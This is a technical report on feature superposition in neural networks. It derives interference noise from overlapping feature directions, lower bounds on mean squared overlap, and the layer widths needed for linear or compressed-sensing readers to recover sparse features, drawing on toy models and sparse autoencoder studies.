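# Feature benefit against interference noise: how many features a network can usefully pack into a fixed width

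## Features, directions and the reconstruction problem

A neural network layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this sentence is in French" or "this word refers to a bridge", and the network represents its value as a coefficient along one direction in the layer's space. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the layer stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature's value then also picks up a little of the other features present, an effect called interference or crosstalk.

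The idea of superposition grew out of the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on data with known features. The networks packed extra features into overlapping directions once the features were rare enough, and the paper describes the outcome as a balance between "feature benefit" and interference. Compressed sensing, an older branch of mathematics, studies the closely related problem of when one can recover a long vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a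 survey of research on networks' internal computations.

### Activations as sums of directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of d numbers, its activation vector h. The number d is the layer's width. The linear representation hypothesis holds that h is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here m is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of d numbers, of length 1 unless stated otherwise), and xᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input. The directions are the same for every input, but the values change, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. The classic evidence that features correspond to directions is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

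The linear representation hypothesis concerns only how a network represents a feature after computing it. Whether a remark is sarcastic is a complicated, nonlinear function of its words, but under the hypothesis the network represents the answer by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to its activations.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively use the third. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, which allows for features that curve or span several dimensions. Calculating interference requires only a narrow definition, in which a feature is one property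 with a single numerical value, represented by one direction.

In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the vector of most interest is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the stream starts as the token's embedding, and every attention layer and every block of ordinary neurons adds its output to the stream.

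Each later layer begins by applying a linear map to the stream. One row of that map is itself a vector of d numbers, and it contributes one inner product with h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A reader, in this sense, is any later component that takes an inner product with h to recover a feature's value. (This passes over layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues also omit, because the neighbouring linear maps can absorb most of it.)

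The residual stream's width runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and all the layers share it. A single block of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the upstream neurons outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the inner products between them, so those are the quantities that matter.

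### Overlap and interference

The overlap of two features is the inner product of their unit directions. It is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Mutually perpendicular unit vectors are linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors. So if the number of features m exceeds d, at least one pair has a non-zero overlap, however the network is trained.

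Two directions in a plane show the effect. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have an overlap of 0.6. If feature 1 is active with value 1 and feature 2 is absent, then h = (1, 0). Reading along w₁ correctly gives 1. Reading along w₂ gives 0.6 instead of 0, which is the same reading along w₂ as when feature 2 is present alone at strength 0.6. If both features are active with value 1, then h = (1.6, 0.8) and both readings are 1.6.

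The general formula has the same two parts. Reading along wᵢ gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summing over every j other than i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. This is a tied readout, which uses the same direction to store and read a feature. A network can also learn a separate reading direction vᵢ, and the interference terms then depend on vᵢ · wⱼ instead.

A term in the sum is zero if the overlap is zero or feature j is inactive, so small overlaps and rare features both reduce interference. The number of directions that can fit with every pairwise overlap below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with d. But small terms still add up, and with k features active at value 1 along random directions, the total is typically about √(k/d).

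Rarity also matters because different combinations of active features can produce the same h. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so when one feature is active, the other two readings are negative. If feature values cannot be negative, a decoder can set those readings to zero. But when all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and h is the zero vector, the same as when nothing is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The arrangement is usable only if such coincidences are uncommon.

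A definition of superposition therefore needs more than a count of directions, since even a plane contains infinitely many. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a set of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the feature, and require it to be at least 1 − ε for a chosen tolerance ε. Elhage and colleagues use a simpler test, which is whether there are more features than dimensions. This report considers that case and keeps the recovery condition.

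A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still have zero overlap, so both features can be recovered without loss.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to a network trained to compress a feature vector into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The network adds a constant, called a bias, to each reading and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The mean squared error measures the reconstruction error as the average of the squared differences between the true values and the outputs.

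Bias and ReLU together act as a threshold. In the plane example, a bias of −0.6 reduces the false reading of 0.6 to 0, but it also reduces the true reading of 1 to 0.4.

The data are synthetic because no one has a list of the true features of a real network. Each input is a vector x of m numbers, one per feature. We can picture these numbers as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron for every feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability is p = 1 − S, so at a sparsity of 0.99 a feature is active on one input in a hundred. In most of the experiments, all features have the same S.

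The network compresses x with a matrix W of d rows and m columns:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and its length is free. A length near 1 means that the network stores the feature, a length near 0 that it drops it. To decompress, the network applies the same matrix transposed, adds a vector of biases b, and takes the ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix WᵀW has m rows and m columns. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the directions, and every entry off the diagonal is the inner product of two different directions, which is to say a source of interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

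L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summing over all inputs and all features

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It reflects that some features help a task far more than others, as a floppy-ear detector would in a classifier of dog breeds. In the first experiments, m = 20, d = 5 and importance is multiplied by 0.7 from each feature to the next, so the twentieth feature has about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The bias can set the output for a dropped feature to that feature's average value, and a negative bias can remove small noise from a stored one.

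The model gains from storing more than d features when the features are sparse, but only if it has the ReLU.

A real transformer differs from the toy model in ways that affect the arithmetic. It is trained to predict the next token, and its loss has no term for reconstructing x. A later layer may make good use of a feature that it could not reconstruct accurately, and each component that reads the features needs only some of them, while the toy model must output all m at once. The toy model also stores values and reads them once, whereas transformer layers repeatedly compute new features from old ones and write them back, so errors can accumulate.

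Most of the toy experiments use features that are independent of one another, unlike real features. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data about which words occur together in passages of text and found that the overlap between related words can help reconstruction instead of harming it. The uniform distribution of feature values is also arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less certain about the geometric arrangements that the toy models learn.

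### Notation and a running example

The same symbols and one set of numbers serve throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| d | width: dimensions of the layer or residual stream | 4,096 |
| m | feature count: features that have a direction | 1,000,000 |
| k | active features: those that are non-zero on one input | 100 |
| p | activation probability of a given feature | 0.0001 |
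| xᵢ | value of feature i | 1 if active, otherwise 0 |
| wᵢ | direction of feature i | unit length |
| Iᵢ | importance of feature i | left open |

Papers on this topic use the same letters for different quantities, so a formula copied from one into another can look sensible and be badly wrong. Elhage and colleagues write m for the width and n for the feature count in their toy models. Prieto and colleagues also write m for the width, as do Shi and colleagues, but both groups write d for the feature count, which is the reverse of the usage here. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), n is the width and k is the total number of features, not the number of active ones.

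The example's numbers are consistent, since a million features, each active on one input in 10,000, give an average of 100 active features per input. If the features are independent, this count has a standard deviation of about 10, which the simpler calculations ignore. There are about 244 features per dimension. These figures, and all those derived from them, are calculations for an invented case, not measurements of any model.

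The sizes are not outlandish, however. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn a large set of directions and re-express each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. These counts are weak evidence about the model's own features, because the researchers chose the size of each set and about 65% of the features in the largest never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic did not publish the model's width.

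Giving every feature the same p is the crudest simplification. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, a hundred times rarer than any feature in the example.

Now suppose that the network could store one more feature, number 1,000,001. If it leaves the feature out, the best it can do is always output the feature's average value, p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p), slightly less than 0.0001, and the loss includes that error multiplied by the feature's importance. Giving the feature a direction can remove most of that error. But the new direction overlaps with the directions of the million existing features, so on the one input in 10,000 where the new feature is active, it shifts their readings slightly, and its own reading picks up noise from the hundred or so features active alongside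 it. Storing the feature lowers the loss only if the reduction in error is larger than the error added by interference, summed over all the affected readings and weighted by each feature's importance.

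## How much noise k active features make

The interference from k active features is about √(k/d), because two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the sum of k independent overlaps is typically about √k times as large as a single one.

### From one overlap to a sum

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates the size of the interference term in the tied-readout formula above:

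Nᵢ = Σ xⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over the active features j other than i

If every direction is an independent random point on the unit sphere, we can fix wᵢ and rotate the coordinates so that wᵢ = (1, 0, …, 0) without changing any inner products. The overlap wᵢ · wⱼ is then the first coordinate of wⱼ, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates of wⱼ add up to 1 and all have the same mean by symmetry, so each averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 4,096, a typical overlap has size 1/64, or about 0.016.

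To get the variance of Nᵢ, square the sum and take the average. Each active feature contributes a squared term, xⱼ²(wᵢ · wⱼ)², which averages xⱼ²/d. Each pair of active features also contributes a cross term with two different overlaps in it, and because those overlaps have independent signs, the cross terms average zero. That leaves

variance of Nᵢ = (1/d) Σ xⱼ²

If every active feature has value 1, the sum of squares is the number of interfering features. The reader of an absent feature picks up noise from all k active features, so its noise has standard deviation √(k/d). The reader of a present feature picks up noise only from the other k−1, so its noise has standard deviation √((k−1)/d). In the running example, these are 0.1563 and 0.1555. An absent feature typically reads as about 0.15 or −0.15 instead of 0, and a present one as about 0.85 or 1.15 instead of 1.

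Narrower layers are noisier. A hundred active features at d = 768 give a standard deviation of 0.36:

| Active features k | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.156 |

Because of the square root, halving the noise takes four times the width or a quarter as many active features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the narrowest of these widths for a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 feature directions, about 34 of which are active at a time. The formula gives noise of about 0.21 of a feature's typical value there, but this figure is rough because the benchmark's features vary in strength and some tend to occur together.

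*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) compares this result to the Pythagorean theorem. Adding k nearly perpendicular unit vectors gives a vector of length about √k, which is 10 in the running example. The component of that vector along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of its length, which is 10/64, or 0.156 as before. The noise stays this small because the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If all hundred had the same sign, they would add up to 100/64, or 1.56, and exceed the signal. The square-root estimate is therefore an average for random directions and may not hold for a learned set. Prieto and colleagues find that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

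With many features active, the noise is close to normally distributed. In the running example, 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations, so a single reading is off by at least 0.5 about once in 700 times. With a million readers, more than a thousand are off by that much on every input, so the width a layer needs depends on the largest noise among its readers as well as on the typical noise.

Other fields studied this problem before anyone applied it to language models. Hyperdimensional computing, for example, represents items as long random vectors and stores a set of items as the sum of their vectors. Vompa derives that the width needed to read all m features correctly is proportional to k log m, and notes that Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing published the same scaling for hyperdimensional computing in 2021.

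### Feature count, unequal values and scale

The number of stored features, m, affects the noise only through k, which is on average p times m. A layer that stores 10,000 features and one that stores a million are equally noisy if each has 100 features active. If all features are equally rare, storing four times as many doubles the noise, so four million features with p = 0.0001 would give noise of 0.31 at d = 4,096. The variance depends only on the average of k, so variation in k between inputs doesn't matter here.

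When active features have unequal values, the sum of their squared values replaces k in the noise formula. In the toy model's data, an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3, and a hundred such features make noise of 0.09 at d = 4,096. This is less noise than if every value were 1, but the features are weaker by the same factor, so the noise relative to feature strength is unchanged.

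When a few values dominate, the noise can stay small however many features are active. Suppose the active features have values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their squares add up to less than 4/3, so the noise at d = 4,096 is at most about 0.018. The strongest features are easy to read, but the seventh has a value of 1/64, or about 0.016, which is already below the noise.

Real language models seem to be closer to this second case. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B and found that the coefficients had extreme outliers, while those from the image model CLIP were flatter. He also tried a decoder that finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Replacing Qwen's activations with this decoder's reconstructions after 32 rounds raised the model's loss by 0.041, compared with 0.100 for an autoencoder that reads every feature in one step. He attributes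 the advantage to the outliers, because removing them first lets the decoder read the weaker features without their interference.

Rescaling the activation vector doesn't change how readable it is, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. Vompa makes this point about RMSNorm, a step in many transformers that rescales an activation vector to length √d. In the running example, RMSNorm lengthens the vector from 10 to 64. A feature with value 1 then reads as 6.4 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the same ratio as before.

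The derivation treated the directions as random, but a trained network's directions are the same on every input. If the directions for "this sentence is in French" and "this word refers to a bridge" overlap by 0.05, then every French sentence shifts the bridge reading by 0.05 times the strength of the French feature. The same active features with the same values always produce the same error, so reading the vector again won't average it away. The error is noise only in that it varies from one set of active features to another.

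Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculate the average error for a fixed set of directions exactly. They assume that every set of k active features is equally likely and that active features have value 1. In the notation used here, if μ is the mean squared overlap over all pairs of different features, the mean squared noise over all readers and all active sets is

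k (1 − k/m) μ + an offset term

The offset term is roughly the square of a reader's average noise. It is large only if the directions tend to point the same way, so that their overlaps share a sign. For random directions in the running example, it is about a ten-thousandth of the first term. Since k/m is also tiny, the mean squared noise is very nearly kμ, where μ is about 1/d for random directions.

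### A floor under the mean squared overlap

A better arrangement could reduce this average only by making μ smaller than 1/d, and there is a limit to how small μ can be. If W is the matrix whose columns are the m unit directions, with m greater than d, then WᵀW contains all the inner products between them.

1. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the squared length of a direction, which is 1. The diagonal therefore adds up to m, and so do the eigenvalues.
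2. W has only d rows, so at most d of the eigenvalues are non-zero. None is negative.
3. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to the least when all of them equal m/d, which gives a total of m²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for m of that total. The squared overlaps between different features therefore add up to at least m²/d − m.
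5. There are m(m−1) entries off the diagonal, so the mean squared overlap is at least

μ ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, reach this floor. With m = 3 and d = 2 the formula gives 1/4, and each pair has an overlap of −0.5, whose square is 1/4. In general, a set of directions reaches the floor exactly when all d eigenvalues are equal, which means the directions cover the space evenly. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame.

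The bound is one of a family that goes back to Lloyd Welch's 1974 article on cross-correlation between signals. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the mean, so the same formula is also a lower bound on the largest squared overlap.

When m is much larger than d, the floor approaches 1/d, the value for random directions. In the running example it is 0.9959 times 1/d, so even a perfect arrangement would only reduce the noise from 0.1563 to 0.1559. With two features per dimension, the floor is about half of 1/d, and a perfect arrangement would reduce the noise by about 30%. Arrangement therefore matters most in layers with few features per dimension, while with hundreds per dimension, random directions are already about as good as any on this average.

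Letting the readers scale down their output makes the squared error much smaller but doesn't make features easier to tell apart. Shi and colleagues compare tied readers with the best possible linear readers for features that have mean zero and equal variance. When the directions are evenly spread, the best reader is the tied reader multiplied by d/m, and the total squared error is m/d times smaller, which would be 244 times in the running example. This reader outputs 0.004 for a feature of value 1 and shrinks the noise by the same factor. The squared error falls because an output near zero is rarely far wrong for a feature that is nearly always absent. The floor applies to readers with a gain of 1, meaning that a feature of value 1 on its own reads as 1, and any comparison of noise levels has to fix the gain this way.

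Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran into this limit with software that can push random directions apart by gradient descent on the sum of squared overlaps. They found that at large widths the random directions were already nearly orthogonal. Some overlaps can still be large when the average is small. In their standard benchmark, after 100 steps of pushing apart, a feature's largest overlap with any other still averages about 0.15, four times the typical overlap of 0.036 at that width. They estimate that a billion features would have similarly large maximum overlaps in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smaller language models.

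Training seems to even out the overlaps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, compares the directions in trained toy models with random ones of the same width. Among the strongly represented features, overlap sizes mostly varied much less than for random directions, especially when the features had similar frequencies. The exceptions were cases where frequencies were most unequal. Evening out the overlaps removes the worst pairs, which helps when only one or two features are active. It does little to reduce the noise from a hundred active features, because the mean square overlap still can't go below the floor.

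### Released dictionaries compared with the floor

Researchers have taken a small distance from the floor as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues tested this interpretation by replacing tied readers with the best linear reader for each feature, which is the vector v that has v · wᵢ = 1 and the smallest total squared overlap with all the other directions. The Capon beamformer, introduced in signal processing in 1969, uses the same optimisation. The optimisation tilts v away from parts of the space where many other features lie.

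How well the best reader can do depends on a number called the feature's leverage:

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ wᵢ

Leverage is between 0 and 1. It is 1 if no combination of the other directions reproduces wᵢ, and close to 0 if a combination with small coefficients does. The best reader's squared overlaps with the other features add up to 1/ℓᵢ − 1, so every reader of a low-leverage feature is noisy.

The leverages of all m features always add up to d. With the total fixed, the sum of the terms 1/ℓᵢ is smallest when every leverage is d/m, and in that case the mean squared overlap is exactly at the floor. The ratio of the achievable mean square to the floor is

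R = (Σ 1/ℓᵢ − m) / (m²/d − m)

This ratio is 1 when the leverages are all equal and rises as they become uneven.

If feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) in a plane and features 2 and 3 share the direction (0, 1), the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and R is 4/3. If a fourth feature shares the direction of feature 1, all four leverages are 1/2 and R is exactly 1, but no reader can distinguish feature 1 from feature 4, or feature 2 from feature 3. Borobia and colleagues make this point in any dimension with stacked copies of a set of perpendicular directions. A set of directions can be exactly at the floor and still be useless, because the floor limits the average overlap, not the overlap of any particular pair.

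Random directions come very close to the floor. The researchers generated seven random sets with the same shapes as the published matrices they were studying, and found R between 1.0000 and 1.0005. With tied readers, random directions would give about m/(m − d) times the floor, which is 1.29 times at 4.5 features per dimension. The best readers remove nearly all of that excess. Being close to the floor is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything.

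They then computed R for 40 published matrices, without running any model. Twenty-four were decoder matrices of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are the learned feature directions. The other 16 came from a model that mixes convolution with attention, and its blocks of neurons write to the residual stream through them. Widths ranged from 576 to 4,096, and the matrices had 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension. Each matrix was further from the floor than the random set of the same shape, with R between 1.0055 and 1.2018.

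The excess noise is modest. R is a ratio of mean squares, so the noise's standard deviation is between 0.3% and about 10% above the floor. The 10% figure comes from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. In the last layer sampled from the same model, the excess was about 0.9% (R = 1.0178). R varied much less with the number of directions per dimension. In one layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, it was 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073 at 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 directions per dimension.

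Some features are also much worse off than the average feature. Borobia and colleagues used the leverages to find a number of active features at which, for at least one feature, every linear reader with a threshold fails on some combination of active features. The 40 matrices reached this point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than the matching random sets. This is a worst-case result, and because it comes from the same leverages as R, it does not independently confirm that the matrices are harder to read.

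A sparse autoencoder might produce uneven leverage whatever it is trained on. To check this, the researchers used autoencoders that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trained and published. One set was trained on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, and the other, with the same recipe and data, on the same layers of an untrained copy with random weights. R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the untrained copy, and the trained model's R was higher in all ten layers. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model learned and not from the fitting procedure, although the evidence is a single pair of models.

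These results are harder to apply to noise inside a language model, because the columns of a decoder matrix are estimates of the model's feature directions, and some may correspond to nothing in the model. A learned feature that never becomes active still has a direction and still changes every other feature's leverage, and Borobia and colleagues had no activation data to identify and remove such features. They may be common, as they were in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder.

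R also gives every pair of features equal weight, while the noise in a network depends on which features are active together. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* points out that a model could separate the features it often reads together and tolerate large overlaps between the others. Such a model would have a higher R than a random arrangement but less noise on typical inputs.

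## How wide a layer must be to read every feature

The number of wrong readings in a layer depends on the threshold that its readers apply. Suppose each reader treats its feature as present whenever the reading is above 0.5. In the running example, noise exceeds 0.5 in about one of every 1,450 readings. Nearly all of the million features are absent on any one input, so on average about 690 absent features are read as present, in addition to the 100 that are present.

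The number of false positives falls steeply when fewer features are active. With 50 active, 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations of the noise, which gives about 3 false positives per input. With 20 active, it is 7.2 standard deviations, which gives one false positive in about 2.4 million inputs. Going from 100 active features to 20 reduces the noise by a factor of only 2.2, but the number of false positives by a factor of more than a billion.

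Missed features are a smaller problem, because there are only 100 features to miss. Noise below −0.5 hides one of them on about one input in 15. A threshold above 0.5 therefore balances false positives and missed features better. Raising it to 0.63 cuts the expected number of false positives from 690 to 28, but misses about one of the 100 real features.

These figures treat the noise as normally distributed and the readings as independent. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is nearly exact for random directions. The directions in that paper have independent normal entries, so their lengths are only approximately 1. Given the length of the activation vector, the readings of the absent features are independent normal variables. The number of false positives on an input then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so where the average is 3, about 5%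 of inputs have none.

### A guarantee for one set of active features

Vompa derives a width at which all m readings are within ε of the true values, except with probability δ. The result holds for any k active features with values between −1 and 1, provided they are chosen before the m directions are drawn at random. The proof has four steps.

1. The overlap U of a fixed direction with a random one has even moments no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d, and its odd moments are zero. It follows that the average of exp(λU) is at most exp(λ²/2d) for every number λ.
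2. A reading's noise N is a sum of at most k such overlaps, each multiplied by a value of size at most 1. The overlaps are independent, so the averages multiply, and the average of exp(λN) is at most exp(λ²k/2d).
3. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The probability that N is at least ε is therefore at most exp(−λε + λ²k/2d). The choice λ = dε/k makes this smallest, at exp(−dε²/2k). Doubling it covers noise of −ε or below.
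4. The probability that at least one of m readings fails is at most the sum of the m separate probabilities, which is 2m exp(−dε²/2k). Setting this equal to δ and solving for d gives the result.

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The fourth step is a union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent.

In the running example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a width of about 15,300, almost four times the 4,096 available. At a width of 4,096, the formula allows up to 26 active features. The required width grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of m, so storing a billion features instead of a million raises it to about 20,800. The bound is somewhat conservative, since under the normal approximation the expected number of false positives falls to 0.01 at a width of about 12,600.

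Reading weak features requires a wider layer. A single threshold can separate present features from absent ones only if the weakest present reading is above the largest absent one, and the guarantee ensures this only if ε is less than half of the weakest active value. If some active features have value 0.1 while most have value 1, ε must be below 0.05. Even at 0.05, the formula gives 1.5 million dimensions, more than the number of features. Activity that belongs to no stored feature also uses up part of the tolerance, and reserving half of ε for it quadruples the required width.

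Vompa tested the prediction in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 stored features, widths from 64 to 512 and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9, running 40,000 trials for each combination. He compared the observed failure rate with one calculated from the normal approximation and the union bound, and kept only settings with at least 100 failures, so that sampling error stayed at about 10% or less. The two rates converged as failures became rarer. They differed most when failures were common and when there were only 2 active features, because a single large overlap then spoils two readings and the union bound counts it twice. Random directions built from three different distributions of entries gave similar results.

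The simulations cover failure rates down to 0.25% in layers much narrower than a language model's, and they confirm the arithmetic only for random directions. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

The formula's constant is correct for a threshold of 0.5. Applied to reading single features at that threshold, the theorem of Li and colleagues gives a boundary of 8k ln m, which matches the formula's leading term at ε = 0.5. As k and m/k grow, a layer slightly wider than 8k ln m reads every feature correctly on nearly every input, while a slightly narrower one misreads at least one feature on nearly every input.

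They also consider a harder task, in which each pair of features has a reader that must detect whether both are present. When log k is negligible next to log m, the width is again a constant times k log m. With a fixed threshold midway between the readings for one and two present features, the constant is 16 if the average number of errors must go to zero, and 8 if it is enough for nearly every input to have no errors. The constants differ because one feature with unusually large noise causes errors in many of the pairs it belongs to. These large batches of errors are rare, so they raise the average but leave most inputs unaffected. Optimising the threshold lowers the constants to 4 and 2. The running example is some way from this limit, since log k there is a third of log m.

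### A guarantee for every set

The probability in these results is an average over random directions. A trained network has one fixed arrangement of directions, so we need to know what share of the possible sets of active features fail under that arrangement. If the failure rate averaged over arrangements and sets is 1%, then at least 90% of random arrangements fail on at most 10% of the sets. The formula therefore gives a guarantee for most fixed arrangements, but it covers only most of the sets. In the running example there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, so even a tiny share of failures is an enormous number of sets.

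In the worst case for an absent feature, the 100 active features are the ones, out of the other million, whose overlaps with it are most positive. Those overlaps average about four standard deviations, or 0.062 each, so the absent feature reads as 6.2. That is 40 times the typical noise and six times the reading of a feature that is present. Because the overlaps are all positive, they add without cancelling, and the noise grows in proportion to k.

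*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the width a layer needs for linear readers to be accurate on every set of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. The required width is close to k², and the upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

The upper bound comes from keeping every pairwise overlap so small that even k of them with the same sign can't add up to ε. Give each direction entries of +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The probability that a particular pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so a union bound over pairs shows that

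d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

is wide enough to keep all of them below μ, except with probability δ. Setting μ = ε/k makes the total noise less than ε whatever the active set, and the width is then of order k² log m.

In the running example, this formula gives 2.6 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own. At a width of 4,096, it covers only 3 active features, compared with 26 for a typical set.

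That comparison uses one particular construction, but the lower bound holds for every choice of directions and linear readers, so no other choice could do much better. Let C be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of reader i with direction j. The proof shows that if d is too small, some row of C contains enough large entries to break the guarantee.

1. Every diagonal entry of C must be within ε of 1, because each feature has to read correctly when it is the only one active. The rank of C is at most d, since C is the product of two matrices that each have d as one of their dimensions.
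2. A theorem by Noga Alon (2003) concerns square matrices with ones on the diagonal and every other entry smaller than some η. If such a matrix has n rows, its rank is at least about log n / (η² log(1/η)).
3. Apply this with η proportional to ε/k to the part of C that belongs to any m/(4k+1) of the features. If d is below about (k²/log k) log(m/k), the rank is too low, so every such group contains a pair of features where one interferes with the other's reading by more than ε/k.
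4. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines a graph must have if every large group of points contains one, shows that the graph has enough lines to put 2k interfering entries in some row of C.
5. At least k of those 2k entries have the same sign. Activating exactly those k features produces noise of more than ε in one reading.

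Applying Alon's theorem to the whole table at once would produce only one bad pair, so the proof works through smaller groups. The result does not specify the constant, so it does not give a number for a particular layer. It also requires k to be small compared with m. At ε = 0.5 with a million features, the stated condition holds for up to 36 active features.

The proof deals with readers and storing directions separately because a feature's reader need not resemble its storing direction. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding one fixed vector to all the storing directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readers. The storing directions become almost parallel to one another, and so do the readers, but every feature can still be read correctly because each reader only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storing directions. If all the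 vectors have length 1 and the tolerance is small, however, each reader must nearly coincide with its own feature's storing direction.

A bias and a ReLU can greatly reduce the average squared error by cutting off small noise, but they do not let a narrower layer read every active set correctly. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound on width for an easier task, in which features are either 0 or 1 and each reader needs only a threshold to separate present from absent. If each reader is scaled so that its own feature, alone, reads as 1, the threshold must be below 1. When the layer is too narrow, at least one reader receives interference larger than 1/k in size from each of k other features, all with the same sign. If that sign is positive, activating those k features makes the absent feature read above 1, and so above the threshold.

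The result extends to any increasing activation function because such a function preserves order. If an absent feature's reading is higher than a present one's, adding the same constant to both and then applying the function can't make the present feature's reading the higher one.

### Solving for all the features at once

A linear reader reads each feature separately. Compressed sensing instead uses decoders that look for a small set of features that together account for the whole activation vector. The standard method, basis pursuit, considers all the feature vectors that would produce the observed h and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. It can recover the values exactly, for every set of up to k active features, at a width of order k log(m/k).

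In the bad case above, the absent feature reads as 6.2, but no multiple of its direction equals h, whereas a combination of the 100 active features equals h exactly. A decoder that compares how well different sets of features explain h can therefore reject the false reading. A linear reader cannot, because it has only the value 6.2.

This works only if different inputs produce different activation vectors. Two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k places, so it's enough that W, the matrix of feature directions, maps no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. The usual condition, restricted isometry, is stronger and requires W to nearly preserve the length of every such vector. Vompa quotes a version in which the squared length may change by less than about 41%. Random directions satisfy restricted isometry at a width of order k log(m/k). The earlier example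 of three directions 120° apart violates it.

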